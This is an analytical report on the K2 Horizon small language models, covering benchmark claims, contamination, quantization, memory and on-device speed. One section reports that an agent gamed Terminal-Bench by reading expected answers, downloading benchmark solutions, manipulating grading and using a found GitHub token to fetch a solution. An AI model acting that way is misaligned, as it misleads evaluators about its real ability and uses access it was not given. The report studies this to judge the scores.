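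This does not prove that the scores are inflated. The set is very large, and a small model retains little of the exact wording of a text it was trained on only once or twice. Rival models may have trained on the same public code. The 7B and 3.7B also lead clearly on Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, whose tasks do not come from these pull requests, so they are good agents even if some SWE-bench answers were in their training data.

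Training on millions of software-repair tasks is also a legitimate reason for a model to do well on a software-repair test. But a high score could come from skill or memorization, and the published results are not enough to tell them apart.

The team could easily check how many of the 500 SWE-bench tasks are in the training data by comparing the project identifiers and pull-request numbers in its records with the project and pull-request number in each task's name. It could then report the models' scores on the remaining tasks. If few remained, it could test both models on repairs that developers made after the training data ended.

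### Passing a test without solving the task

A model can also exploit a weakness in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. The K2 Team checked the 375B's Terminal-Bench runs for this but does not report a similar check of the small models.

The 375B attempted each of the 89 tasks eight times and passed 500 of the 712 attempts. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the full record of each pass, along with the task and its reference solution. It flagged 24 passes, or 4.8%, as reward hacking. Counting them as failures lowers the 375B's score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

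In eight of the flagged passes, the agent read the expected answer from files left over from task setup. In five it copied the fix from the original project's public code, and in another five it used correct results hidden in the supplied files, such as the project's version history. It downloaded the benchmark's own solution in four cases and manipulated the grading in two.

In one case, the agent had to recover a damaged database. When it opened the database, it accidentally deleted the file it needed. It then found a GitHub access token on the machine, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded the solution. It carried out the recovery using only data from that repository.

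Small models may cheat more or less often than a large one. If the 7B cheated at the same rate, excluding those passes would lower its Terminal-Bench score from 44.6% to about 42.5%. Even if Qwen3.5-9B never cheated, the 7B would lose its lead only if it had cheated in about a third of its passes. The same is true of the 3.7B and Qwen3.5-4B. Reward hacking is therefore unlikely to explain either lead.

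On SWE-bench Verified, the team blocked internet access while the agent worked, so the model could not download a fix. It might still have found one in the files on the machine.

A solution that genuinely passes a benchmark can still fall short of what a developer would want. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of software projects to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) indicates.

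The comparison with human developers is unequal because developers usually revise their work after feedback, while the models had only one attempt. METR also stresses that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. The 7B's 72.4% is therefore better evidence that it beats Qwen3.5-9B at this kind of work than that it could fix 72% of a project's faults unaided.

### The claims "best under 10B" and "best under 4B"

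MBZUAI called the 7B the best-performing model under 10 billion parameters. At launch, the 7B came first on all eight benchmarks IFM listed on its model card, but the claim was less clear-cut than these results suggested.

But the card didn't use the same rivals in every row. It compared the 7B with Mistral Small 4 on SciCode, but with Gemma 4-12B in most other rows. In the technical report, Gemma scores 38.2% on SciCode, well above the card's 31.6% for the 7B. IFM may not have had Gemma's score in September. The card also left out LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, the other three tests on which a rival leads in the technical report.

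Gemma 4-12B is too large to count against a claim about models under 10 billion parameters. Without it, the 7B leads on eight of the 11 tests, nearly ties Granite on two and trails Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA Diamond. That is the best overall record of the three models, and the 7B's lead in agentic coding is large. But the claim is too broad for general use, because Qwen3.5-9B does better on science questions and MMLU-Pro and follows detailed instructions more reliably.

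MBZUAI claimed that the 3.7B had the best reasoning of any model under 4 billion parameters. The scores support this in contest mathematics, where the 3.7B leads Qwen3.5-4B by 5 points on AIME 2026 and almost 14 on HMMT. It also leads on HLE, but it trails by 8 points on GPQA Diamond, which tests scientific reasoning.

The size limit in the claim counts only the backbone, but Qwen3.5-4B's backbone is about the same size as the 3.7B's, so comparing the two is reasonable. Granite 4.2-3B is nominally smaller than both and beats the 3.7B by five points on LiveCodeBench. It may be the better choice for someone who needs short programs rather than an agent.

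Both claims also depend on when the comparison was made. The K2 Team compared its small models with Qwen3.5, although Alibaba had already released Qwen3.8 at larger sizes. Qwen3.8-27B beats K2 Horizon's 32B by 17 points on Terminal-Bench and scores twice as high on τ³-Banking. A small Qwen3.8 model with even part of that improvement could overtake the 7B on the agentic tests where the 7B now leads.

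## The 0.9B beside other models near one billion parameters

The 0.9B is good at contest mathematics and short programs, where it beats a model with about twice as many parameters. It is weak at graduate-level science and at calling software functions. The K2 Team compares it with two models of similar size and a larger one, in per cent, with the best score in each row in bold:

| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 0.9B | MiniCPM5-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B |
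|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | **48.5** | 40.4 | 0.2 | 38.8 |
| HMMT February 2026 | **25.8** | 23.3 | 0.6 | 22.7 |
| HumanEval+ | **79.9** | 65.2 | 16.5 | 75.6 |
| MBPP+ | **68.0** | 60.6 | 35.4 | 67.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | **37.4** | 33.5 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| BFCL v4 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | **43.6** |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 26.3 | 11.9 | **54.9** |
| HLE | 5.4 | **6.5** | 1.1 | 2.6 |

Some of the 0.9B's leads over Qwen3.5-2B are small. It solves one more of the 378 exercises on MBPP+ and seven more of the 164 on HumanEval+. Its lead is clear on LiveCodeBench, where it solves about 80 more of the 1,055 problems.

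The 27.3% on GPQA Diamond is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4

This gives a k of about 3% for the 0.9B, or six of the 198 questions, and 40% for Qwen3.5-2B. HLE is less informative at this level. Some of its questions are multiple-choice, so a weak model can gain a few points by guessing. Qwen3.5-2B scores below the 0.9B on HLE despite doing much better on GPQA.

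### Why Qwen3.5-0.8B scores below chance

Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 11.9% on GPQA, less than half of what guessing would give. Qwen publishes the same score for the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons before it answers, so poor testing by IFM did not cause the low result. The K2 Team's own run gave 11.6%. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Reasoning)* (2026), a web page that relays measurements by Artificial Analysis, lists 11.1%, while *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) on the same site lists 23.6%.

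The most likely explanation is that many attempts in thinking mode never reach a readable answer and so count as wrong. If the model's answers were no better than guesses, a score of 11.9% would mean that about half of its attempts produced no usable answer. Its base version, which has had no post-training, scored 27.6% in the K2 Team's tests.

Unfinished reasoning may also explain the 0.2% score on AIME 2026. In the K2 Team's earlier test, with 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems, that score amounts to two right answers in 960. The 0.9B's 48-point lead matters to anyone choosing between the two models, since an unfinished answer is useless, but it is weak evidence of which model reasons better when both finish.

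Qwen3.5-0.8B also has a backbone about a third smaller, and it accepts images, an ability none of these tests measures. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 9 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 16 for Qwen3.5-2B, so beating it is weak evidence that a model leads the size class.

### What post-training changed

The 0.9B's scores rose sharply in post-training on four of five tests for which IFM gives results from before and after:

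| Benchmark | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 12.3 | 48.5 |
| GSM8K | 53.1 | 88.2 |
| MBPP | 53.2 | 70.4 |
| IFEval (strict, per instruction) | 49.5 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 27.3 |

The later scores come from IFM's *K2-Horizon-0.9B-Uno* (2026), the model card for the 0.9B version of the Uno add-on. The test settings may differ between the two columns, but the increases in mathematics and instruction following are probably too large to be explained by that alone.

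The pattern fits how the K2 Team trained the model. A contest problem contains nearly all the information needed to solve it, so a small model can make up for its size by taking many small steps. Reinforcement learning on maths and coding trained the 0.9B to do this. A graduate-level science question often depends on a specific fact, which practice at reasoning does not supply if the model lacks it. A lack of science in post-training does not fully explain the flat GPQA score, because the team also trained a science expert.

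The 0.9B model scores 78.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. It scores only 7.2% on AA-Omniscience, which asks for facts without offering options.

A mid-training score can greatly understate a finished model's ability to follow instructions. The 0.9B averaged 43.1% on IFEval at mid-training, far below the finished Qwen3.5-0.8B's 61.0%. On the per-instruction measure, the finished 0.9B scored 80.8%, well above the 65.8% that the K2 Team measured for Qwen.

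### Is size the limit on knowledge?

After mid-training, the 0.9B scored 44.4% on MMLU, little more than half the 3.7B's score. Size probably explains part of that gap, but the 0.9B also trained on less than a quarter as much text. Size cannot explain why it trails Qwen3.5-0.8B, which scores 53.2% with a backbone about two thirds as large. Qwen's base version scores 52.9%, so its lead did not come from post-training. Qwen may have trained on more text, or on text that covers more of the subjects in MMLU.

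The 0.9B's MMLU score may also be too low. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test with up to ten options per question, the 0.9B scored 40.3%, only four points below its MMLU score. Qwen's base version dropped from 52.9% to 36.5%. After the same correction for guessing, the 0.9B's scores are about 26% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro, which is odd because MMLU-Pro is harder. The scoring software may have failed to read some of its MMLU answers. Alternatively, its skill at calculation may have helped more on MMLU-Pro, which has more questions that a model has to work out.

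OpenBMB's models give better evidence that size matters. *MiniCPM5 2B* describes a model trained with a scaled-up version of MiniCPM5-1B's recipe. Artificial Analysis measured the 2B at 70.2% on GPQA Diamond and the 1B at 27.8%. The larger model has nearly three times as many backbone parameters, but it also had newer training data, and GPQA tests reasoning as well as knowledge, so the gain doesn't come only from storing more facts in the weights.

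Some of the 0.9B's gains in mathematics may come from finishing more answers within the token limit. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B* reports that reinforcement learning and distillation raised that model's average score on maths, code and instruction following by about 16 points and cut the share of responses that hit the token limit by about 29 percentage points. If the same happened to the 0.9B, its rise on AIME would partly reflect shorter or better-controlled reasoning. Counting the unfinished attempts at both checkpoints would show how much of the rise came from this.

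### MiniCPM5-1B, the closer rival

MiniCPM5-1B, released in May 2026, needs almost exactly as much memory for its weights as the 0.9B, with 1.081 billion total parameters compared with 1.078 billion. MiniCPM5-1B has 0.40 billion parameters in its input and output tables and 0.68 billion in its backbone. The 0.9B has a smaller vocabulary, so its tables need fewer parameters and its backbone can be 30% larger.

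The programming comparison with MiniCPM5-1B depends on whose scores one uses. IFM lists 65.2% for that model on HumanEval+, but OpenBMB reported 78.7% in a discussion on the model's page, which would cut the 0.9B's lead from 24 exercises to two. On MBPP+, IFM lists 60.6% and OpenBMB 63.0%. Both give 33.5% on LiveCodeBench, where the 0.9B leads by about four points.

The 0.9B's results show how much the evaluation setup matters. It scores 79.9% on HumanEval+ but 62.8% on the original HumanEval, which has the same problems and fewer tests. Any program that passes the stricter tests should also pass the original ones, so the two scores cannot come from the same answers scored in the usual way. The runs probably differed in their prompts, output limits or scoring. The 17-point difference is larger than the 0.9B's lead over MiniCPM5-1B in IFM's table.

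In contest mathematics, the output limit matters most. When a user limited MiniCPM5-1B to 16,384 tokens per problem, it solved three of the 30 AIME 2026 problems (10%), compared with the 40% that OpenBMB reports. OpenBMB replied that the model needs a limit of at least 65,536 tokens because it writes about 33,000 per problem on average. At 32,768 tokens, the minimum IFM recommends for the 0.9B, nearly half of MiniCPM5-1B's attempts would be cut off before they finished. A fair test would give both models the same high limit and report how many tokens each used.

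IFM's model card gives MiniCPM5-1B the same 40.4% score on AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. One of the two could be a copying error, but the user reports that OpenBMB claims 40% for 2026, which suggests that the 2026 figure is about right.

### Models missing from the comparison

Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B belongs in the same size class, but the K2 Team does not include it. OpenBMB tested it together with Llama 3.2 1B, an older model from Meta. These are its results beside IFM's for the 0.9B:

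| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 0.9B | MiniCPM5-1B | LFM2.5-1.2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 86.2 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 15.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 78.7 | 61.6 | 36.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 3.8 |
| BBH | – | 71.9 | 57.3 | 26.1 |
| IFBench | – | 46.7 | 41.7 | 22.9 |
| τ²-bench | – | 79.5 | 19.6 | – |

BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The 0.9B clearly outperforms LFM2.5-1.2B in programming and on AIME, but scores slightly lower on MATH-500.

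The K2 Team describes the 0.9B as "holding up against models twice its size". That is true of Qwen3.5-2B in maths and programming, but other models around 2B are stronger. OpenBMB's comparison gives these scores, again with IFM's for the 0.9B:

| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 0.9B | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B | LFM2.5-2.6B | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 48.5 | 29.0 | 39.8 | 45.2 | **86.5** |
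| HMMT February 2026 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 33.7 | **63.8** |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 20.2 | 42.9 | 42.1 | **69.1** |
| BFCL v4 | 28.0 | 43.6 | 36.6 | 61.1 | **66.6** |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 55.8 | **70.2** |

IFM reports scores for Qwen3.5-2B that are almost ten points higher than OpenBMB's on AIME 2026 and LiveCodeBench, so it did not make this rival look weak. A ten-point gap between models tested by different developers may therefore reflect the test settings. MiniCPM5-2B leads the 0.9B by 38 points on AIME 2026 and 39 on BFCL, which are far larger gaps.

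MiniCPM5-2B has 2.5 billion parameters in total, so its weights need more than twice as much memory as the 0.9B's. It does better than the 0.9B on every test in the table, so it is the better choice for a device that can hold it. The names of two of its training datasets end in "2609", which suggests that OpenBMB released it in September 2026, so IFM may not have had its scores when K2 Horizon launched.

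None of these tests covers simple everyday requests. In the discussion on MiniCPM5-1B's page, one user wrote that nearly all models of about 1B answer Mercury when asked for the third planet from the sun, even though many can list the planets in order. The user ranked LFM2.5-1.2B and Llama above MiniCPM5-1B for such requests. The user tried only a few private prompts, without thinking mode, and did not test the 0.9B, but similar questions are worth trying before using the 0.9B as a general assistant.

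### Best of its size in mathematics, reasoning and tool use?

**Mathematics.** MBZUAI's claim holds for contest problems, but by a modest margin. The 0.9B leads MiniCPM5-1B by 8.1 points on AIME 2026 (between two and three problems), but by only 1.3 points on AIME 2025 and by less than one problem on HMMT. There is no sign that memorisation explains the lead, since the 0.9B scores higher on AIME 2026 than on the 2024 (43.3%) and 2025 (41.7%) editions. On the easier MATH-500, it solves 27 fewer of the 500 problems than MiniCPM5-1B. The two models are close enough that testing them under identical settings could change their order.

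The evidence does not settle the reasoning part of the claim. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* lists a GPQA Diamond score of 27.8% for that model, half a point above the 0.9B's, and both scores are near chance. On AA-LCR, the 0.9B scores 18.0% and MiniCPM5-1B scores 6.0%, although the two tests may have used different versions of the benchmark. On BBH, MiniCPM5-1B scores 71.9% and the 0.9B scores 43.8%, but the 0.9B's score is from before post-training.

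The claim has the least support in tool use. The 0.9B leads the two models near its size on BFCL by less than three points, and all three score below 30%. MindStudio's *K2 Horizon local models tested* names BFCL as one of the 0.9B's strengths, but this is true only in comparison with other models of about 1B. IFM's model card gives only the overall score, so it is unclear whether the model fails at single calls or mainly at longer tasks.

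MiniCPM5-1B also scored 81.0% on the telecom cases of τ²-bench, a strong result measured by Artificial Analysis rather than by the model's developer. Neither of IFM's model cards for the 0.9B lists a score on that test. For a small assistant that mainly needs to call tools, there is currently better evidence for MiniCPM5-1B.

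## Memory, quantization and running on phones, laptops and watches

MBZUAI launched the 0.9B as a model for watches and glasses, and the 3.7B and 7B as models for phones. Two months later, the K2 Team named larger devices for each, with phones for the 0.9B and "consumer hardware" for the other two. The later description is more realistic. All three models can fit on a current phone when compressed, but the long reasoning behind their benchmark scores takes far more memory and time than a short reply.

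### The memory budget

A device has to hold the model's weights and its KV cache. The original weights are in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each number. If the cache uses the same format, its size per token is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × 2

The first 2 counts the key and the value stored for each token, and the last 2 is the number of bytes per number stored. For the 7B, this gives 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB, per token. The 3.7B has the same layers and heads, so its cache is the same size. The 0.9B has fewer layers and smaller heads, so it needs 56 KiB per token.

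These are the totals for weights and cache together, in GiB (one GiB is about 1.07 GB):

| Model, BF16 | Weights | Total at 4K tokens | Total at 32K | Total at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| 3.7B | 9.4 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 27.4 |
| 7B | 16.8 | 17.3 | 21.3 | 34.8 |

The software also needs some working memory. At the 7B's full context of 512K tokens, the cache alone takes 72 GiB.

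A long cache also slows the model, because generating each token requires reading the whole cache as well as the weights. Reading the cache takes as long as reading the BF16 weights at about 34K tokens for the 0.9B, 60K for the 3.7B and 108K for the 7B. If reading memory is the bottleneck, the model runs at half its initial speed at that length. The K2 Team also measured a substantial slowdown in every model as the context grew.

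Reasoning fills the cache just as a long document does. IFM recommends leaving room for at least 32,768 output tokens, which takes 4.5 GiB of cache for the 3.7B or 7B and 1.75 GiB for the 0.9B, not counting the user's prompt. The SWE-bench Verified runs allowed up to 256K tokens, or 36 GiB of cache.

### How quantization works

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version, the software divides the weights into small blocks and uses the largest weight in each block to set a scale. It then stores one scale per block and a small whole number per weight. Multiplying the two gives an approximation of the original weight.

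Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.254. With eight bits, the whole numbers can run from −127 to 127, so the scale is 0.254/127 = 0.002. A weight of 0.015 becomes 7.5 steps, which rounds to 8 and comes back as 0.016. With four bits, the numbers run from −7 to 7, so the scale is about 0.036. The same weight is less than half a step, so it rounds to zero.

The K2 Team offers the small models in several compressed formats:

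- **GGUF** is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. Each K2 Horizon collection has the original BF16 and five compressed versions. Q8_0 uses eight bits per weight plus a scale for every 32 weights, or 8.5 bits on average. Q4_K_M uses four bits for most weights and six for some of the more sensitive ones.
- **MLX** is Apple's software for running models on its own chips. All three small models have BF16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions.
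- **FP8** stores weights as 8-bit floating-point numbers and suits recent Nvidia graphics processors. Only the 7B has this version among the small models.

The 7B's weights need about 10.3 GiB in FP8, compared with 8.9 GiB in Q8_0, because FP8 leaves the model's large input and output tables at 16 bits.

### What quantization costs in accuracy

The K2 Team tested each GGUF version on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2026, with a context of 65,536 tokens. Each cell below gives the size of the weights and the average score:

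| Format | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.0 GiB, 58.8% | 9.4 GiB, 73.2% | 16.8 GiB, 79.4% |
| Q8_0 | 1.1 GiB, 57.9% | 5.0 GiB, 71.4% | 8.9 GiB, 79.7% |
| Q6_K | 0.8 GiB, 56.4% | 3.9 GiB, 71.9% | 6.9 GiB, 79.4% |
| Q5_K_M | 0.7 GiB, 56.7% | 3.4 GiB, 71.8% | 6.0 GiB, 80.1% |
| Q4_K_M | 0.6 GiB, 53.5% | 2.9 GiB, 66.3% | 5.2 GiB, 77.3% |

The compressed 7B sizes come from a community conversion by the user deeonline. Its page labels them GB, but they match the model's parameter count only if read as GiB. The sizes for the other two models are calculated assuming the same number of bits per weight. They are close to the file sizes in PollardWeights' model cards for another set of conversions, *K2-Horizon-0.9B-Pollard* and *K2-Horizon-3.7B-Pollard*.

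When quantized to Q4_K_M, the 7B lost 2.1 points, the 0.9B lost 5.3 and the 3.7B lost 6.9. The two larger models that the K2 Team tested in GGUF, the dense 32B and the mixture-of-experts 36B-A4B, lost none.

Some of the 3.7B's loss may not come from using fewer bits. Its score drops by 1.8 points in Q8_0, which is usually almost lossless, and then barely changes down to five bits. The BF16 baseline used the original files instead of GGUF, so a difference between the programs that run the two formats could explain that first drop. Going from five bits to four clearly hurts the model, lowering its score by 5.5 points while saving less than half a GiB. Q5_K_M is therefore a much better choice than Q4_K_M for this model.

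For about 5 GiB of memory, the 7B in Q4_K_M is a better choice than the 3.7B in Q8_0. In the table, the 7B scores 77.3% despite heavier compression, while the 3.7B scores 71.4% and takes nearly as much memory.

Differences of less than a point are probably due to chance. The 7B even scores higher in Q5_K_M than in BF16. The scores are comparable only within this set of tests, because the 7B's BF16 average on the same seven benchmarks is different in the FP8 tests, at 85.0%.

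FP8 lowered that average to 83.8%. Most of the loss was on MBPP and AIME 2026, where the 7B's scores each fell by 3.4 points. Unlike the GGUF formats, FP8 also rounds the numbers that pass between layers, which may be why it lost more accuracy than Q8_0. Agentic scores changed little, with Terminal-Bench 2.1 falling from 39.1% to 37.1% and τ³-Banking rising from 25.8% to 26.8%.

### Why the smaller models lose more

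The K2 Team reports that quantization hurts the two smallest models most, but does not explain why. This is likely partly because small models have less redundancy. When several parts of a network contribute to the same result, their rounding errors partly cancel, and a large network has more such parts.

The amount of training may matter as well. The 0.9B and 3.7B trained on about the same number of tokens per parameter, far more than the 7B or the 32B. A model that has learned more per weight probably depends more on each weight's exact value. This would explain why the 3.7B lost at least as much as the 0.9B despite being four times as large. But the smaller models also have more training per parameter, so the scores don't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Compressing early and late checkpoints of the same model would be a better test.

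Small rounding errors can do more harm in long reasoning. If rounding added a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 10,000-token solution would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. A small model may be more vulnerable because it assigns the right token a lower probability even before rounding.

Tests on ordinary text can miss this kind of damage. PollardWeights measured the 0.9B's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and found that it rose from 13.01 at 16 bits to 13.05 in Q6_K and 13.27 in Q5_K_M. Yet the K2 Team's own Q6_K version lost 2.4 points on the benchmarks, although that loss includes some noise and the two conversions assign bits differently. PollardWeights' smallest version, at about three bits and 0.57 GB, has a perplexity of 14.50, so its damage is visible even on ordinary text.

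All the GGUF tests used short prompts, and the K2 Team acknowledges that these tests do not show how accurate the compressed models are at long contexts. The tests also do not cover agentic tasks, where an error in one command can affect everything that follows.

### How fast the models can run

When a device serves one user, the speed of generation mostly depends on how quickly the device can read its memory:

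maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

The A19 Pro chip in Apple's 2025 iPhones has a memory bandwidth of 76.8 GB per second, and the M6 in its newest laptops reaches 170, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). Apple advertises 50% more bandwidth for the iPhone 18 Pro, which implies about 115 GB per second.

Using Q8_0 for the 0.9B, Q5_K_M for the 3.7B and Q4_K_M for the 7B, the upper limits are:

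| | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights read per token | 1.0 GB | 3.2 GB | 5.0 GB |
| iPhone 18 Pro, short text | 111 tokens/s | 36 | 23 |
| iPhone 18 Pro, after 32K tokens | 39 tokens/s | 14 | 12 |
| M6 laptop, short text | 163 tokens/s | 53 | 34 |
| M6 laptop, after 32K tokens | 58 tokens/s | 21 | 17 |

Compressing only the weights makes the cache the bottleneck sooner. In these formats, reading the cache takes as long as reading the weights at about 18K tokens for the 0.9B, 22K for the 3.7B and 34K for the 7B. The 3.7B loses most of its speed advantage over the 7B on long texts because its cache is just as large. At 128K tokens, it would be only about 8% faster.

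The time for a whole answer follows from adding up the reads. If W is the size of the weights read per token, K the cache per token, B the bandwidth and n the number of tokens in the answer, then

time ≈ (W × n + K × n²/2) / B

The second term grows with the square of the length because each new token requires reading all the earlier ones. An answer that used all 32,768 tokens would take at least 9 minutes on the iPhone with the 0.9B model, 27 with the 3.7B and 35 with the 7B. On the laptop, it would take 6, 18 and 24 minutes. Many questions need far fewer tokens, but difficult mathematics can need that many or more.

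Real speeds are lower than the theoretical maximum. Deeonline measured about 48 tokens per second for the 7B in Q4_K_M on a computer with an M5 Pro chip and 24 GB of memory. At 5.0 GB per token, that means reading about 240 GB per second, which is nearly four fifths of the theoretical maximum if the M5 Pro has twice the 153.6 GB per second that MacRumors gives for the basic M5. This was a quick check that the files worked, so the measured speed is only rough. At the same efficiency, the 7B would start at about 18 tokens per second on the iPhone.

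The K2 Team's account of deployment includes one speed measurement on a personal computer, 59.6 tokens per second on a Mac Studio, but it is for the much larger 36B-A4B. The account gives no speed, battery use or temperature for any of the models on a phone or watch.

Heat is likely to matter on a phone, because a chip that gets too hot has to slow down. Apple's claim of up to 40% better sustained performance for the iPhone 18 Pro suggests that heat limited the previous iPhone Pro. Battery use could be noticeable too. If a phone drew five watts while running the 7B model, a 35-minute answer would use about 3 watt-hours, roughly a fifth of a typical phone battery.

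Asking for less reasoning would save time, memory and power. The models accept medium and low effort settings, but IFM warns that these reduce accuracy. All of IFM's published scores come from the high effort setting, so they do not show how well the models perform when giving the short replies that suit a phone best.

### Software support

At launch, none of the usual programs for running models at home could load K2 Horizon. Deeonline found that the standard version of llama.cpp gave an "unknown model architecture" error for the 7B, as did Ollama and LM Studio, two popular applications that can use GGUF files. Users had to build IFM's modified copy of llama.cpp, though IFM had asked the llama.cpp project to add its changes. IFM initially offered only BF16 files, so the community made the first compressed versions.

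By November, the K2 Team had added its own compressed files and stated that they run on llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio. It is less clear whether the standard versions of these programs are enough. They are according to the model card in PollardWeights' *K2-Horizon-7B-Pollard*, but according to the card for the 0.9B, users need IFM's copy of llama.cpp until the llama.cpp project accepts the changes. The K2 Team still lists llama.cpp among its own code. IFM's copy may fix the "unknown model architecture" error.

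Users should also set a context limit when starting the 7B. Software that reserves cache for the full 512K window would need 72 GiB, even for a short question. Deeonline's example sets the limit at 8,192 tokens, so the cache takes just over 1 GiB.

Support on Apple's MLX is also incomplete. The K2 Team's MLX files include their own code for the model because mlx-lm, the standard MLX program for language models, did not yet support the architecture. Running the model in oMLX, another MLX program, requires version 0.6.4 or later with a K2 Horizon patch, according to hermitdave's *K2-Horizon-7B-oQ4e*. A developer would have to build a compatible version of one of these programs into a phone app, which is manageable for a company but an obstacle for someone who just wants to try the model.

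### Rivals with a smaller cache

The 7B needs the same cache as Qwen3-8B, whose attention layout it shares. Alibaba's next generation needs much less. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, but only eight use ordinary attention. The other 24 summarise earlier text in a state of fixed size, which does not grow with the context. With four KV heads of 256 numbers each, the cache takes

2 × 8 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 bytes per token,

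or 32 KiB. Qwen3.5-4B has the same attention layout and the same cache. At different lengths, the caches compare as follows:

| Context | K2 Horizon 3.7B and 7B | Qwen3.5-4B and 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 4.5 GiB | 1.0 GiB |
| 128K tokens | 18 GiB | 4.0 GiB |
| 256K tokens | 36 GiB | 8.0 GiB |

Qwen3.5-9B's weights take about as much memory as the 7B's, so most of the difference in memory use comes from the cache. At 128K tokens, with both models at about five bits per weight, the 7B reads roughly two and a half times as much data from memory for each token as Qwen3.5-9B does. Google's DiffusionGemma saves memory another way, with five of every six layers attending only to nearby tokens.

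Full attention gives every layer direct access to all earlier text, which may help the model recall exact details. But the 7B's accuracy on RULER began to fall well before 128K tokens, so its larger cache does not guarantee that it uses long texts well.

The K2 Team is working on compressing the cache and plans to release that work separately. Storing the 7B's cache at eight bits would roughly halve it to 72 KiB per token, still more than twice what Qwen3.5-9B needs at 16 bits. The 7B is a much better coding agent than Qwen3.5-9B by IFM's scores, but agentic coding also fills the cache fastest.

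### Which devices suit each model

With the compressed formats used for the speed estimates, the models need this much memory for weights and cache, in GiB:

| Model and format | 4K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B, Q8_0 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| 3.7B, Q5_K_M | 3.9 | 7.9 | 21.4 |
| 7B, Q4_K_M | 5.8 | 9.7 | 23.2 |

The 0.9B might run on a watch, but only for short replies. *Apple Watch & Vision Pro apps* (Bresson, 2026) describes an app that runs language models on an Apple Watch without a phone or internet connection. It supports a 700-million-parameter model from Liquid AI on the Watch Ultra and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the Series 11 that uses about one bit per weight. The larger model's weights should take about 0.2 GB, a third of what the 0.9B needs in Q4_K_M. The app answers single questions and does not save conversations.

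An Apple engineer also warned in *Fondation Models + Core AI on watchOS* on the Apple Developer Forums that a watch "isn't the place to run larger models" because of its size and battery. In its launch statement, MBZUAI doesn't name any watch that has run the 0.9B model or give a speed. Even if the model fits on a watch, its abilities are poorly suited to one. It is best at contest mathematics, which needs long reasoning, and weak at factual questions and calling functions, which are more useful on a watch. There is no more evidence that it runs on glasses than on a watch.

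The 0.9B model fits comfortably on a recent phone, even with the 32,768 output tokens that IFM recommends. The 3.7B and 7B models are a tighter fit because the operating system and other apps need part of the phone's memory. Apple's folding iPhone Duo reportedly has 12 GB and Samsung's foldables have up to 16 GB, according to TrendForce.

The 7B can therefore run on a 12 GB phone with a few thousand tokens of context, but a long reasoning task would need 9.7 GiB, leaving too little memory for everything else. The 3.7B is more practical, though it would still need 7.9 GiB at 32K tokens. MBZUAI's claim that the 7B is "small enough to run on a phone" is true for short exchanges, but the model's benchmark scores relied on uncompressed weights and much longer contexts, so a phone may not match them.

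**Laptops.** Of the three models, the 7B suits a laptop best. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run it in Q4_K_M with a context of 32K tokens if few other programs are open. One with 24 GB can run it in Q5_K_M with 64K tokens, which together take 15 GiB. The 7B clearly led Qwen3.5-9B on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a 64K context and uncompressed weights. Using the full 256K tokens allowed in the SWE-bench runs would take about 42 GiB, so a machine with 64 GB would be needed.

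The 3.7B model makes sense on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, or where the user needs most of the memory for other work. On a laptop with more memory, it has little advantage over the 7B, because its cache is no smaller and its speed on long texts is almost the same.

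## Uno: drafting several tokens at once

Uno is a set of add-on weights that lets the 0.9B and 7B models produce several tokens at a time without changing the probability of any output. For a single user, it makes the 7B about 2.2 times as fast, but the 0.9B only about 1.2 times as fast. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and also tests it on Qwen3-8B.

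### Why the processor is idle

When a model generates text for one user, the processor spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. In IFM's speed tests on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre processor, the 7B generates 176 tokens per second, which uses about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

Processing several tokens in one pass takes little extra time, because the processor reads each weight once and applies it to all of them. This is easy for a prompt, where all the tokens are known, but harder when generating new text, because each token depends on the ones before it.

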